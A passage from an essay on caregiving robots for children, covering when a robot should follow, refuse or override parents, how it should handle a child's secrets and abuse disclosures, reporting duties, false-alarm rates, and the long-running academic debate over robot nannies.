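1. If the child is about to come to serious harm, prevent it by the mildest means that will work, and call an adult.
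2. Otherwise, follow the parents' rules within their ordinary discretion, and tell the child whose rule it is.
3. Refuse any order to harm the child or seriously deceive her.
4. Leave the rest to the child.

"Ordinary discretion" covers rules that a parent could reasonably enforce in person, even if another parent would choose differently. It includes rules about homework, bedtime, sweets and screens, but not rules that put the child at significant risk of serious harm.

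Under this rule, Misty should have done what the father asked if it could. It might have told the girl, "Your dad wants you to try by yourself first, so I'll only give hints. If you think that's unfair, tell him why." That would have respected his authority and given her the chance to be heard that Article 12 is meant to protect. If Misty couldn't change its behaviour, it should have told the father who could. The girl might still have asked Google, but a robot doesn't have to make a parent's rule impossible to break.

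### A second story at bedtime

Nora, the four-year-old who found the berry, wants a second story, but her father has told the robot to read only one. The robot says, "Dad said one story tonight. Shall I ask him if we can have two tomorrow?" It doesn't tell her that the book is tired or that the other stories are asleep, which might work just as well but would be untrue.

Nora may not accept this. When Temi told one boy that it was time for bed, he told it to shut up. Another child in the same study said that the robot wouldn't hit him, so its reminders didn't matter much "unless it tells my parents". The rule doesn't allow the robot to lock the bedroom door or hold Nora in bed. The robot can repeat the message calmly and then fetch her father.

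The case is harder if her father never mentioned stories. The fourth part of the rule would then leave the decision to Nora, who might choose eleven. Small children need adults to fill such gaps, and the robot shouldn't treat a parent's silence as permission. With a four-year-old, it should keep to the family's usual routine and ask if it isn't sure. It could leave more to an eight-year-old. Article 5 likewise says that parents' guidance should fit the child's "evolving capacities".

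The robot should also notice when a rule no longer fits the situation. If Nora wants a second story because thunder has frightened her, her father would probably agree to it, so the robot should call him rather than repeat his rule to her.

### A snack the child is allergic to

Nora is allergic to peanuts. Her mother, in a hurry, tells the robot to give Nora a biscuit from the blue tin. The robot reads the label and finds that the biscuits contain peanuts.

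The robot should not give Nora a biscuit. It should keep the tin out of reach, offer her something it knows is safe and tell her mother what is on the label. Refusing respects her mother's intent, even though it looks like disobedience, because her mother was trying to feed her and would be horrified if the robot did exactly as she said. If Nora has already eaten a biscuit, the robot should alert an adult immediately and call the emergency services if she shows signs of a serious reaction or no adult responds.

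Suppose her mother answers, "I know. The doctor wants her to have a little." This could well be true, since doctors treat some peanut allergies with small, measured doses. The robot can't examine the treatment plan or judge whether a whole biscuit is the right amount, so it should leave it to her mother to give her the biscuit. The robot can reasonably decline to serve a snack on weaker evidence than it would need to snatch one from a parent's hand, because declining interferes with the parent far less.

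### Running towards a road

Nora is in the front garden when her ball rolls through the open gate, and she runs after it. The robot has no time to call her father first. It should shout "Nora, stop!" If she keeps going, it should block her way or hold her, provided it can do so without hurting her. It should call her father while it acts or straight afterwards.

Whether the robot can do any of this depends on its body. A small robot on wheels may not catch a four-year-old on grass, and a heavy one might knock her down. Diekema's requirement that a treatment not itself put the child at serious risk applies here too. But if the worst the robot could do is bruise her, it should take that risk, because a car could kill her.

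For many robots, the important decision is which jobs to give them in the first place, because the rule can't make up for giving a robot a job it shouldn't have. If a robot can't stop a running child, her parents should not leave it in charge of her near an open gate, and its maker should tell them so before they buy it.

### An order to frighten the child

Nora keeps getting out of bed. Her exhausted father tells the robot to say that a monster under the stairs eats children who leave their rooms.

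The robot should refuse and offer to say something true instead, such as "Dad wants you to stay in bed. He's just downstairs." Many loving parents have invented a monster, and one monster probably wouldn't cross Diekema's threshold of serious harm. But Nora may lie awake terrified of something she can't check. Taylor's test fits the case better, because a parent has a duty not to terrify a child for convenience, even if she gets over it by morning. Article 19 of the Convention also requires states to protect children from "mental violence". One tired father's monster would hardly count, though the argument would be stronger if he asked for it every night.

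The robot may still tell Nora frightening things that are true. Telling her that a car could hurt her very badly may scare her, but it gives her a reason to stop at the kerb. The rule also allows some untruths. If Nora asks whether the tooth fairy is coming, the robot can play along with her parents, who will tell her the truth in their own time. The rule relies on the word "seriously" to distinguish the tooth fairy from the monster, and people will disagree about the cases between them. In those cases, it helps to ask whether Nora would feel betrayed if she found out later.

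The robot is now applying a stricter standard than many families do, and a parent could object to that. But the father can still tell the story himself, and a robot sold to thousands of families could frighten thousands of children with the same monster.

### Two parents who disagree

Nora's mother lets her watch cartoons before dinner, but her father tells the robot not to allow it. Both decisions are within a parent's ordinary discretion, so the second part of the candidate rule requires the robot to follow both, which it can't.

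Parents in Cagiltay's sessions wanted their word to override their children's. One asked for a hierarchy in which "Mom and dad, their word goes no matter what", but this doesn't help when the parents disagree. Article 18 of the Convention says both parents share responsibility for raising a child, which gives the robot no reason to prefer either. If the robot obeyed the latest instruction, the parent who spoke last would prevail, and Nora would soon learn which one to ask. If it always followed the stricter parent, that parent could veto anything the other allowed.

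Arnold and Scheutz mention a stock answer for a robot that gets incompatible commands, which is to specify whom it is authorised to follow on that issue. This works if the parents have settled the matter beforehand, for example by agreeing that Nora's mother decides about screens. If they haven't, the robot should tell them both about the conflict and ask them to choose. Until they do, it should keep to whatever the family normally does. It can tell Nora, "Mum and Dad have told me different things, so I've asked them to decide," but it shouldn't tell her which parent it thinks is right.

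This is good enough for a disagreement about cartoons, but not for one between separated parents about whether one of them may collect Nora from home. A court may already have decided that, and a robot that relied on one parent's account could hand her to someone the court had ordered to stay away. The robot should keep her safely where she is and call the adult who is responsible for her that day.

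### When the robot misjudges what it sees

Every part of the rule depends on the robot interpreting the situation correctly, and current robots often don't. When Temi reached a likely spot, it took a photograph and had a language model interpret it. The robot told one boy to mind his screen time when he was reading a book with a friend. In another home, a closed door led it to judge a playroom much messier than it was. The families mostly laughed about these mistakes, because the robot only talked.

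The father and daughter would laugh less at the robot's mistakes if it acted on them. Suppose a robot recognises 99% of real dangers and wrongly sees danger in only 1% of harmless moments. If there are 1,000 harmless moments for every dangerous one, it will raise about ten false alarms for each real one. Those false alarms are a nuisance if the robot only says "wait" and calls Dad, but if it seizes the child by the arm, it will do so about ten times needlessly for every time it saves her. This is the main reason a robot should use the mildest response that will work.

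Even when false alarms are mild, a child who has heard the robot shout "Stop!" ten times without seeing any danger has good reason to ignore the eleventh warning. Children's trust fell quickly after errors in Flanagan's naming game. The maker could reduce false alarms by making the robot less sensitive to signs of danger, but it would then miss more real ones. A child's trust in the robot's warnings therefore depends partly on how the maker weighs false alarms against missed dangers.

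The robot may also mistake one person for another. Temi once gave a daughter a reminder meant for her mother. If a robot made the same mistake with an instruction, it would treat a child's "two more stories" as a parent's rule under the candidate rule. Parents should set rules in a way that a child can't easily imitate, such as through an app with a passcode, but a child should be able to tell the robot that she is hurt or frightened without one.

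Parents also can't assume that a robot will follow a rule just because they have stated it. *RobotValues* (Han, Kim and Jo, 2026) tested ten small, openly available models of the kind used to plan robots' actions on more than 8,700 invented household scenes, in which each possible action favoured a different value, such as safety, privacy or efficiency. Without instructions about which value to put first, the models tended to favour safety and fitting in with people's routines over privacy. When the researchers told a model to prioritise a value that matched its usual choice, it picked a suitable action between 65% and 80% of the time. When the value conflicted with its usual choice, this fell to between 13% and 25%, while picking at random would have scored about 20%.

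Some failures occurred because the models didn't identify which action served which value. But even when they did, they made the requested choice only 16% to 29% of the time. Larger models may do better, and training on such scenes raised one small model's score from 18% to 78% in the conflicting cases. The scenes and most of the labels came from AI systems, so the percentages don't show how often a robot in a real home would go wrong. Still, a maker who wants a robot to follow a father's homework rule should test whether it does so when it would usually help.

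The rule is weakest against harm that builds up slowly. A child who often goes without dinner, or whose parent screams at her most evenings, may never be in the immediate danger that the first part describes. The third part stops the robot from joining in, but doesn't require it to act on what it sees. For harm that is not imminent, Diekema recommends continuing to talk to the parents, which is reasonable for a doctor but less so for a robot that the parents can switch off. The adult the robot would normally call may also be the one causing the harm. To protect the child, the robot might have to tell someone outside the family, and it might know about the harm only because she had confided in it.

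## A child who tells a robot a secret

In 2011, Cindy Bethel and colleagues tested whether young children would tell a robot a secret an adult had asked them to keep. They hoped robots might one day help professionals interview children who may have been mistreated. *Robot-Mediated Interviews* (Wood, Dautenhahn and colleagues, 2013) reports that 41 children aged four and five took part. An investigator told each child a secret and asked them not to tell anyone. The child then played follow-the-leader with a Nao robot and, separately, with another adult. During a break in the game, the child had a chance to share the secret and was asked five questions meant to draw it out.

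The children were about as likely to tell the secret to the robot as to the adult, and they needed a similar amount of prompting from each. But the statistical comparison was inconclusive, so one of the two could still have been moderately better at eliciting the secret. Each child also met both, and a secret is probably easier to tell the second time.

In the experiment, the secret belonged to the investigator, and nothing bad would happen if the child told it. A child whose uncle has told her to keep quiet has far more to fear, so the experiment is better evidence of how easily a four-year-old gives up a harmless secret than of whether a frightened child would reveal a serious one. A home robot that asks friendly questions all day could collect many secrets, even if nobody planned it.

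### Bullying and distress

Researchers have since asked children about their own troubles, but mostly those aged eight and over. The evidence that children are more likely to reveal bullying to a robot than to an adult is weak, though Nida Itrat Abbasi, who led one of the studies of children's troubles, told the University of Cambridge in 2022 that other researchers had found this. In *Using Robots to Interview Children about Bullying*, Bethel et al. (2016) had a robot question 30 children aged 8 to 12 and a person question another 30. The children questioned by the robot were more likely to say that fellow pupils got teased about their looks, but few other answers differed significantly, so this difference may be due to chance.

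A robot also needs to do more than get a child to talk. *Exploring the Application of Social Robots in Understanding Bullying Perpetrators* describes three weeks of conversations with children aged 9 and 10 who had bullied others. The children opened up to both a robot and a person, but the person learned more about why they had bullied.

In Abbasi's study, 28 children aged 8 to 13 each spent 45 minutes with a Nao robot that asked about happy and sad memories and read out standard questions about mood and anxiety. Some told it things they had not put in an earlier online questionnaire. Children who seemed to be struggling gave more negative answers to the robot than they had online, and the others gave more positive ones. Abbasi suggested that children may feel they won't get into trouble for sharing secrets with a robot.

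No person asked the children the same questions, so they might have opened up to any patient listener. The pattern may also be partly an artefact of how the children were grouped. If the researchers used the answers given to the robot to decide who was struggling, that group would include children who happened to answer gloomily that day. Their answers to the robot would then look worse than their earlier ones even if the robot had no effect.

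A parent and several researchers were watching from the next room. Children who think a robot won't get them into trouble may not consider who else is listening.

Some children wrongly expect a robot to keep what they tell it private. Henkel, Baugus and colleagues (2019), in *User expectations of privacy in robot assisted therapy*, analysed 142 interviews about bullying with children aged 8 to 17. Robots conducted 75 of the interviews and people conducted 67. Afterwards, 19% of the children who had talked to a robot said that it would protect their privacy, compared with 7% of those who had talked to a person. Several reasoned that a robot would gain nothing by telling. Yet a researcher had told every child that the session would be recorded, and two more researchers listened from another room through microphones and chose what the robot said next.

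Nobody asked the children directly whether the interviewer would keep a secret, so more of them may have believed this than mentioned it. The difference between the robot and the person came largely from the teenagers. When Henkel and colleagues counted remarks about either privacy or not being judged, 44% of the teenagers made them about a robot and 15% about a person. Among children aged 8 to 12, the figures were 18% and 9%, or roughly seven children and four. One participant held back because "it's a robot and I don't know where it was going to".

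These studies were about bullying and low mood, and none tested whether a child would tell a robot that a parent had hurt her. There is even less evidence about preschoolers. Three- to six-year-olds in Stower's experiment tended to pick the robot as someone to tell a secret to, but they were choosing between characters in a video.

### What six families would let a robot pass on

*Our business, not the robot's* (Levinson, McKinney and colleagues, 2024) asked parents and children together what a home robot should be allowed to record and repeat. The researchers ran a workshop at a science museum in Indiana, where families met Haru, an expressive tabletop robot from the Honda Research Institute. Eight families came, but the analysis covers six. It excludes children under seven, who had struggled with the materials, and an aunt and niece who lived apart.

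Parents and children first filled in booklets separately, answering yes or no to questions about Haru, a robot in somebody else's home. Could Haru remember that Ellie loves chocolate chip cookies? Could it tell her parents, if they asked, that she had eaten an extra one? Could it notice from Carter's frown that his homework confused him? The children said yes more often than their parents did, and parents and children agreed on only about half the questions. They then filled in the booklet again together.

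Parents tended to accept the child's decision on homework and tidying up, especially if the child gave a reason. One mother disliked the idea of a robot storing pictures of her daughter's face to detect confusion. The girl said it was fine "if it's my personal one". Her mother took this to mean the pictures would stay on the robot, and agreed. A father thought a boy should remember on his own to return his brother's toy, but he gave way when his son still liked the idea of a warning from Haru.

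Overall, though, the joint answers were closer to the parents' original answers than to the children's. In the booklet about a child's bedroom, which included the tidying questions, the final answer matched the parent's 64% of the time and the child's 20%. That booklet also asked whether Haru could tell a toy company that a child wished for a purple car, and every family said no.

The clearest objections to a robot telling on a child came from parents, in response to the question about the extra cookie. One girl was happy for Haru to tell, but her mother said a robot didn't need to "tattle" and that she wanted to hear the truth from her daughter. Another mother said it was the child's business. These parents valued the child's chance to own up more than the information.

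Levinson and colleagues didn't ask about a child in danger. A boy came closest to raising the subject when his mother said she didn't want Haru to see into the kitchen, because people should be able to sneak food in private. He asked what would happen if "a bad guy" got in, and she answered that she might walk in naked. They first put their stamp halfway between yes and no, then chose no after hearing more about how the camera worked. A mother who would rather not hear about a cookie would presumably want to know if a babysitter had hit her son, so the families' dislike of tattling isn't enough to decide what a robot should do with a serious secret.

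### Who should hear it?

If a robot reports everything, it betrays children whose secrets its maker invited. Companies sell robots as friends and make them seem to have feelings, which may encourage social trust. A girl who tells such a robot that she wet the bed, and then hears her father mention it at breakfast, may decide that telling anyone is a mistake. That would do serious harm if she later had something worse to tell.

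If the robot reports nothing a child tells it, others in the house might not find out that somebody is hurting her. An adult who knew and kept quiet would be hard to forgive, and a company that programmed the robot to keep quiet would deserve much the same blame.

For most secrets, telling a parent is the natural compromise. But if the robot tells a parent who is hurting the child, he will learn that she talked, and he could punish her and switch off the robot before anyone else finds out.

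The right answer therefore depends on what the child says. Suppose Nora, the four-year-old from the garden, tells her robot that she broke her brother's toy car and hid it behind the sofa. The robot should encourage her to own up but leave the decision to her. If there are sharp pieces on the floor, though, the robot should tell her father about them.

Keeping the secret gets harder when Nora's father asks the robot who broke the car. The robot shouldn't lie, but refusing to answer could give Nora away. If it says "ask Nora" only when she is guilty, her father will soon work out what that means, so it would have to answer every such question the same way, even when it knows nothing. Her parents are still entitled to overrule this and have the robot report breakages, but then it should tell Nora about the rule before she confesses.

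Suppose Nora says she doesn't want to go to school because a boy waits for her by the coats. Her parents can help and the robot can't, so it should try to let them know without going behind her back. It could say, "Dad would want to know about that. Shall we tell him together?" If she says no, it could ask again the next day. If she starts refusing food or says the boy has hurt her, it should tell her father and let her know it is doing so. An eight-year-old could reasonably have more say in the timing than Nora.

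Finally, suppose Nora says, "Grandpa hit me." He may have hit her with his fist or with a balloon. The robot should not ask a string of questions to find out which. Wood and colleagues took advice from London police officers who interview children, and followed British guidance that lets a child first tell the story freely. Children recall events most accurately without prompting, and leading questions can spoil a statement as evidence. A robot that asked "Did Grandpa hit you hard?" might lead Nora to say something a court would later have to disregard. It could instead say, "I'm glad you told me. I'm going to get someone to help," and keep a record of her exact words.

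If Grandpa lives elsewhere and nothing suggests that her parents are involved, they should get the message at once. If she names her father, the message should not go to his phone, and her mother may also be afraid of him and unable to act on it. Someone outside the household who is trained in child protection should read it first and decide whom to contact.

Parents would have to accept this arrangement when they set up the robot, and some would refuse, since few want a stranger reading what their child says in her bedroom. A maker could limit the intrusion by passing on only the worrying remark and a minute or so on either side, but this would still be more intrusive than a baby monitor.

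### Duties to report

The law requires many people who work with children to report suspected abuse. California's Child Abuse and Neglect Reporting Act lists the occupations it covers, which include teachers, doctors and the staff of licensed nurseries. Anyone in these jobs who reasonably suspects abuse must telephone the authorities as soon as practicable and send a written report within 36 hours. A babysitter whom parents hire privately is generally not on the list, although anyone may make a report.

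In New South Wales, Australia, the duty to report falls on people whose paid work includes providing children with health care, welfare, education or children's services, and on managers who directly supervise such services. They must report if they have reasonable grounds to suspect that a child is at risk of significant harm, a threshold similar to Diekema's for overriding parents.

Both laws place the duty on people, so a robot can't owe it, and neither names the makers of robots. A company that only sells the robot is in much the same position as one that sells baby monitors, while a company that runs weekly lessons through it looks more like a tutoring service. In New South Wales, a manager at the second kind of company who read a worrying transcript might have a duty to report it, though the legislators presumably had human tutors in mind. If only software had processed Nora's words,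 it is unclear whether anyone at the company would legally count as having suspected anything.

A US federal law comes closer to covering robot makers. It requires online service providers to report apparent images of child sexual abuse when they learn of them, but not to search for them. The law could well apply to a robot company that stored pictures on its servers, but it would not require the company to report a child's statement that someone had hit her.

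A caregiving robot could spend more time alone with a child than her nursery teacher does, while the people who make and run it have no comparable duty to report suspected abuse. Legislators could extend that duty to companies, but a company afraid of prosecution would probably report every ambiguous remark.

### What parents can see now

Toy companies mostly leave monitoring to parents. Curio, whose toy rocket Grok is for ages 3 to 12, said in a statement to NPR, published by OPB, that it encourages parents to monitor conversations in its app. Curio says it deletes the audio after software transcribes it, keeps the transcripts for 90 days, and will delete them sooner if a parent asks. Miko, whose Miko 3 is for ages 5 to 10, says its dashboard shows parents how the robot is being used.

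Transcripts that parents can read are close to the worst possible design for a child whose parent is hurting her, because that parent can see what she said and have the record deleted. A company could show parents only what the toy said, but a reply such as "I'm sorry Daddy shouted" would still reveal what the child told it.

Automatic alerts are aimed at older children. OpenAI's parental controls for ChatGPT, introduced in September 2025, covered linked accounts of teenagers aged 13 to 17. If the system detected signs that a teenager might be thinking of self-harm, a small team of people would review the case and could notify the parents. Meta has announced alerts for parents whose teenagers repeatedly search for self-harm content in a short time. A newsletter for parents, The Cap's *This AI toy story is wild*, asked how many searches count as "repeatedly" and how short a "short" time is.

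Neither system would suit a four-year-old. She doesn't type searches, and she may describe something terrible in words that sound like a game. Both systems also alert a parent, which is sensible for self-harm but may be disastrous if the danger comes from someone at home.

Any stored conversation can also leak. 700WLW's *AI Toy Maker Reportedly Exposed Thousands Of Responses To Children* (2026) reports that a database belonging to Miko was open to outsiders until someone alerted the company, and that another toy company, Bondu, had reportedly exposed transcripts of children's chats. Miko says it saves no voice recordings, but text can reveal a child's secret just as well as audio can.

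### Why most alarms would be false

Suppose a company builds an alarm that listens for signs that somebody is harming a child. The figures here are invented. One child in 100 is in danger, and the alarm correctly flags 90% of those children. It also wrongly flags 5% of the children who are safe.

Out of 10,000 children, 100 are in danger. The alarm flags 90 of them and misses ten. It also flags 495 of the other 9,900, so only 90 of the 585 children it flags, or about 15%, are in danger.

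Most alarms are false because real danger is rare, as with a robot's warnings about physical danger. For half of the flagged children to be in danger, the alarm could wrongly flag at most about 0.9% of the safe ones.

The period the error rate covers also matters. If the rate is 5% a year, most families will never have a false alarm. If it is 5% a day and each day's errors are independent, more than half of the safe children will have set off the alarm within two weeks. In practice, the same children would probably set it off repeatedly, because some families play rougher games or have a grandfather who jokes about murdering whoever ate the last biscuit.

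The response to a flag matters more than the 15% itself. If a trained person just reads a few lines, 495 false alarms among 10,000 children may be acceptable in order to find 90 children in danger. But if every flag leads to a police visit, 495 families will go through a frightening investigation for nothing, and social workers will have less time for the children who need them.

Human review raises the share of reported cases that are real, but it has drawbacks. Suppose the reviewers dismiss 90% of the false alarms and mistakenly dismiss 10% of the real ones. About 50 safe children and 81 endangered ones remain, so 62% of the cases that go further are real. But 19 of the 100 endangered children have now been missed, and strangers have read private remarks from 495 families whose children were safe.

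Families with nothing to hide could also react badly to an alarm that went straight to them. A mother who got a message that her husband might be a risk to her daughter would find it hard to forget, even if the girl had been describing a cartoon.

A suspicion of abuse is much more likely to be correct when a child says outright that someone hurt her, because far more than one in 100 children who say this are in danger. A maker would do better to build a robot that responds to plain statements than one that guesses at abuse from a child's tone or drawings. Like most adults, the robot would then miss children who never say anything.

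### What the robot should say first

A robot should never promise to keep a secret unless it will. In *Designing Social Robots for Inclusive Child Wellbeing Assessment*, Dogan, Geijer-Simpson and colleagues (2026) asked 14 parents and professionals about robots that would assess the wellbeing of children aged 8 to 11. The participants supported children with language disorders or children whose families had fled their homes. They wanted children to know that other people would see what they told the robot, and that someone would act on a serious concern. They also wanted an adult nearby who could follow up immediately. One said the purpose was "that someone else should understand the child", not that the child should share secrets.

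A clinic can put an adult in the room, but parents may buy a caregiving robot precisely because no adult is free. The explanation then has to come from the robot, at a time when Nora can use it. When she says, "Can I tell you a secret?", the robot should answer before she goes on:

"You can tell me. I keep little secrets, like surprises. If someone hurts you or scares you, I'll get a grown-up to help, even if they said not to tell."

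Those words are only honest if they describe what the product actually does. If Nora's parents can read every conversation, the robot has to say, "Mum and Dad can see what we talk about." If a reviewer outside the family may read some of it, her parents need to know that too. The robot could check that Nora has understood by asking her what it would do if someone hurt her, and explain again if she gets it wrong.

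The best argument against an honest warning is that it might stop a frightened child from speaking. The participant who held back from the robot interviewer for fear of where their words would go had understood the situation correctly. But all 142 children in the bullying interviews knew about the recording, and most still talked. Some still thought the robot would keep what they said private. It seems that some children will keep talking after a single warning and still believe the conversation is private.

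Researchers could use Bethel's game to test whether a warning affects children's willingness to tell a robot a secret. The robot would tell half of the children beforehand that it might pass on what they said, and would give the others no warning. The secret could be as harmless as the hiding place of a toy. If the warned children shared the secret as often as the others, the researchers should ask them who else would find out, to check whether they had missed the warning.

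Even if the warning kept some children quiet, the robot should not falsely promise to keep a secret. The promise might lead a child to disclose one secret, but she would then discover that the robot had lied to her about what frightened her most. The robot could instead suggest someone else who would listen, by saying, "If you don't want to tell me, you could tell your teacher."

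## The dispute over robot nannies since 2010

Nora may tell her robot secrets partly because nobody else is free to listen. In *The crying shame of robot nannies* (2010), Noel and Amanda Sharkey of the University of Sheffield asked what would happen to children who spent much of their time with a robot. They concluded that nobody should use one as a child's main carer. The journal *Interaction Studies* published the paper and replies from other researchers in the same issue, and the argument has continued since.

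### Why long absences worried the Sharkeys most

The Sharkeys did not object to robots as toys, teaching aids or subjects of research, but they worried about what kind of robot nanny would sell. Parents already used television to keep children busy, but children soon get restless in front of it, and somebody has to keep checking on them. A robot nanny would be worth buying only if it let parents stay away for longer, by keeping the child safe and amused and, ideally, by forming a bond with her.

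The Sharkeys saw an early sign in online reviews of the Hello Kitty Robot, a talking machine that stayed in one place but recognised faces and called children by name. One mother wrote that it kept her 18-month-old occupied for hours while she worked. The Sharkeys could not confirm that the reviews were genuine, and one or two read like jokes.

The Sharkeys expected far more capable robots within 5 to 15 years, and feared that these would harm children's attachment. Attachment is the bond that leads a small child to seek comfort from a particular adult and explore confidently when that adult is near. It is secure when the carer notices what the child needs and responds to it. A robot might recognise a sad face, but a good carer also works out whether the child has lost a toy or heard her parents fighting the night before. The Sharkeys thought that a child in the near-exclusive care of a robot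 would at best become insecurely attached to it, and would more likely develop an attachment disorder.

Nobody could ethically test the effects of leaving young children in the care of robots, so the evidence came from studies of deprivation and day care. Children who grew up in Romanian orphanages did much worse intellectually than children who grew up in their own families. Baby monkeys clung to a cloth-covered dummy for comfort but grew up behaving abnormally. Three- to five-year-olds in home day care had ordinary levels of a stress hormone if their carer was attentive, while children in groups with less individual attention had raised levels. The orphanage and monkey studies show the effects of extreme deprivation. The day-care research is closer to a few hours with a robot, but it compared more and less attentive carers rather than people and machines.

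The Sharkeys considered some illusions harmless. A puppet show, for example, also makes small children think that an object has a mind. In their view, the illusion becomes harmful when it lures a child into a false relationship or leads her parents to overestimate what the robot can do.

The Sharkeys also asked whether a robot should record a child who thinks she is alone with a friend, and whether she could later destroy the recordings. They found it hard to object to a robot that stops a child from running into traffic, but the same robot might take away her doughnuts to prevent obesity. The rule suggested for Nora's robot would leave the decision about doughnuts to her parents, since it allows physical force only against serious and immediate harm. The rule doesn't resolve the Sharkeys' deeper doubt about whether a robot could tell the two situations apart.

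The Sharkeys also argued that robot nannies could make it harder to hold parents accountable for neglect. A British court sent two parents to prison for two years for leaving a 16-month-old alone for up to three hours on about three occasions, although the child was not physically harmed. The Sharkeys thought negligence would be difficult to prove if a robot had been watching and the parents could have got home within a couple of minutes. Better robots would therefore weaken children's main legal protection, because emotional harm would remain as hard to prove as before. They also wanted manufacturers to share the blame if clever design had misled the parents.

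### The forecast in 2026

The 15 years ended in 2025. The Sharkeys had said that their dates were rough, and their most accurate prediction was about conversation. They expected robots to hold superficially convincing conversations with young children within 5 to 10 years. The chatbot toys of 2025 could do this, probably a few years later than predicted.

Sharkey and Sharkey overestimated how soon robots could provide physical care. They thought it might not be long before a robot could meet a child's physical needs for as long as her parents wanted, and in *The Rights and Wrongs of Robot Care* (2012) they described exclusive care by robots as "no longer science fiction". In 2026 caregiving robots mostly provide company and lessons. They can't replace a toddler's parents for a day because they can't do physical tasks such as dressing her.

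Language models have also weakened one of the Sharkeys' arguments. They doubted that anyone could find rules for pitching an answer at a particular child's level, but a language model doesn't need such rules because it learns from examples. A robot that uses one can still be a poor carer, like the toy that misheard a sad three-year-old and called itself a happy bot. A robot that had overheard the parents' fight might respond better to the child the next morning. But it would have to listen to the family all day, so making it more sensitive could easily make it more intrusive.

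### The case that robot nannies would do little harm

The best-known reply came from Joanna Bryson, then a computer scientist at the University of Bath. In *Why Robot Nannies Probably Won’t Do Much Psychological Damage*, she predicted that companies would want to avoid liability for harm to a child, so they would sell their robots as toys or monitoring devices, describe them modestly and print warnings on the box. Parents would discover that a robot, like a television, keeps a child busy, but they wouldn't mistake it for a carer. A responsible person would stay close enough to handle an emergency, and the robot would let that person give more attention to other things or manage more children without exhaustion.

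If Bryson is right, the Romanian orphanages are the wrong comparison, because the robot adds to human care instead of replacing it. In *Strange Carers*, Petters, Waters and Schönbrodt use attachment theory to support her. They compare a part-time robot to a nurse who carries out a doctor's plan and calls the doctor when something goes wrong. A child might get used to the robot and even go to it when upset, if only to make it fetch her mother. But she would probably not use it as a base for exploring or grieve if it disappeared, as children do with the few people they are attached to. She would stay attached to her parents, and the quality of their care would matter most for her later development. This doesn't excuse parents who keep handing her to the robot, since she may well notice that they are unavailable.

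Prescott (2013), in *Sunny uplands or slippery slopes?*, objected to the form of the Sharkeys' argument because small doubts about each step of a slippery slope add up. If every falling tree has a 90% chance of knocking down the next one, only ten trees will fall on average. The arithmetic is right, but it assumes that the steps fail independently. A parent's long working hours make every step more likely, so a family that has taken the first few may be more likely than average to take the next.

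Prescott also recalled the 1970s, when people feared that day care would damage children by separating them from their mothers. Researchers now accept that good nurseries can benefit children from difficult homes. This history is a fair warning against panic, but a nursery is full of people, so its success is weak evidence about leaving a child with a machine for an afternoon.

Bryson raised a concern that the Sharkeys had missed. Because robots are more predictable than people, some children might come to prefer them and bond less well with parents and friends. She suggested studying people who would rather play online games against a computer than against other people. She added that a robot might instead give such children stability and comfort, so a link between liking machines and being withdrawn would not prove that the machines had caused the withdrawal.

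### Did companies undersell their robots?

Bryson's legal forecast, that companies would not advertise robots as childminders, is the easiest part of her argument to check. *Social robotics for children* (Dosso, Riminchan and Robillard, 2023) examined the websites of 21 children's robots on sale in 2021, and these companies were behaving as she predicted. Of the 653 claims the paper collected about what the robots did, only 19 concerned safety or security, while 251 concerned education and 205 interaction.

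Nineteen of the 21 websites, however, stated no limits to their claims, and 12 described the robot as having feelings or motives, in one case promising that it "loves you back". The makers avoided claiming responsibility for a child's safety but, on pages written for parents, encouraged the belief that worried the Sharkeys most. Dosso and colleagues looked only at the websites, and the makers may have been more careful in the small print.

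Bryson also warned manufacturers that legislators might ban robots after a few rare cases of neglect, as had happened with baby walkers. California's pause on chatbot toys partly supports her warning, although its supporters worried more about the toys' conversations with children than about neglect by parents.

Carme Torras, another of the original commentators, thought robot nannies had an advantage because they do not come and go as human nannies do, and don't tell lies (*Robbie, the pioneer robot nanny*, 2010). Recent toys make both claims look optimistic. FoloToy withdrew its talking bear for a time, and Miko 3 told a tester that it would be "very sad" if he left. Torras did foresee that the trouble would start with companies selling robots as emotional substitutes for people.

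### The Sharkeys' response

In *Robot nannies get a wheel in the door* (2010), the Sharkeys accepted part of Bryson's argument and used it to support their own. They agreed that robots would probably enter homes by stealth, without any company advertising a nanny. Blay Whitby, another commentator, had described how well-intentioned parents might limit the child's time alone with the robot at first, until long working hours wore the limits down. A warning on the box would not stop this, and it reminded the Sharkeys of a San Francisco shop that sold marijuana pipes under a sign saying they were only for tobacco.

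They defended their choice of an extreme case as an engineering method: push a system until it breaks, then work backwards to find where the trouble began. This is a reasonable way to begin, but neither they nor their critics had the data to work backwards. A parent can't learn from the orphanage studies whether the trouble begins at two hours of robot care a day or at eight.

Other commentators had argued that children soon notice how limited a robot is. David Feil-Seifer and Maja Matarić, who build robots to help people socially, reported this of children aged 5 to 15. The Sharkeys replied that a child can become fond of a robot without thinking it socially competent, just as she can with a teddy bear. Later experiments support them. The Dutch children who were told 14 times what a robot lacked thought it much less human than the other children did, but felt about as close to it.

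### When parents trust the robot too much

A parent's mistake about a robot could matter more than a child's, because the parent decides how long to leave the child with it. Borenstein, Howard and Wagner (2017), in *Pediatric Robotics and Ethics*, discuss such mistakes with robots that treat children, such as therapy coaches and exoskeletons (powered frames that help a child move). They say people overtrust a robot when they accept a risk because they think it can do something it can't, or accept too much risk because they expect the robot to reduce it. A father who leaves the garden gate open because the robot is watching his child makes the second mistake.

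They fear that a parent might let a robot coach continue an exercise while the child is in distress, assuming it knows best when to stop. They also think some parents of chronically ill children may choose a robot over an equally good treatment simply because it is a robot. Their main evidence about robots comes from the mock emergency in which adults followed a robot that had just navigated badly. Many of those adults said the robot knew more than they did or could not fail. Parents might be quicker to overrule a robot, because they know their own child far better than those adults knew the robot's route. The experiment didn't test this, since no participant had a child to protect.

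Borenstein and colleagues suggest a robot that works only when the main caregiver is nearby or has given permission. This would rule out the long absences that worried the Sharkeys, but for the same reason, a company selling free time to parents is unlikely to build it. They also consider robots that fail on purpose to keep people alert. The timing would have to be right, because an exoskeleton that annoys a child by stopping before she climbs a ladder could injure her by stopping when she is halfway up. The game in which Nora's robot guesses the number of socks is a much safer way to show that a robot can fail.

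### What parents say they want

In a 2012 European survey that Prescott cites, 60% of respondents wanted to ban robots from the care of children, elderly people and disabled people. The question covered all three groups together, so the result doesn't show how many objected to robots caring for children in particular.

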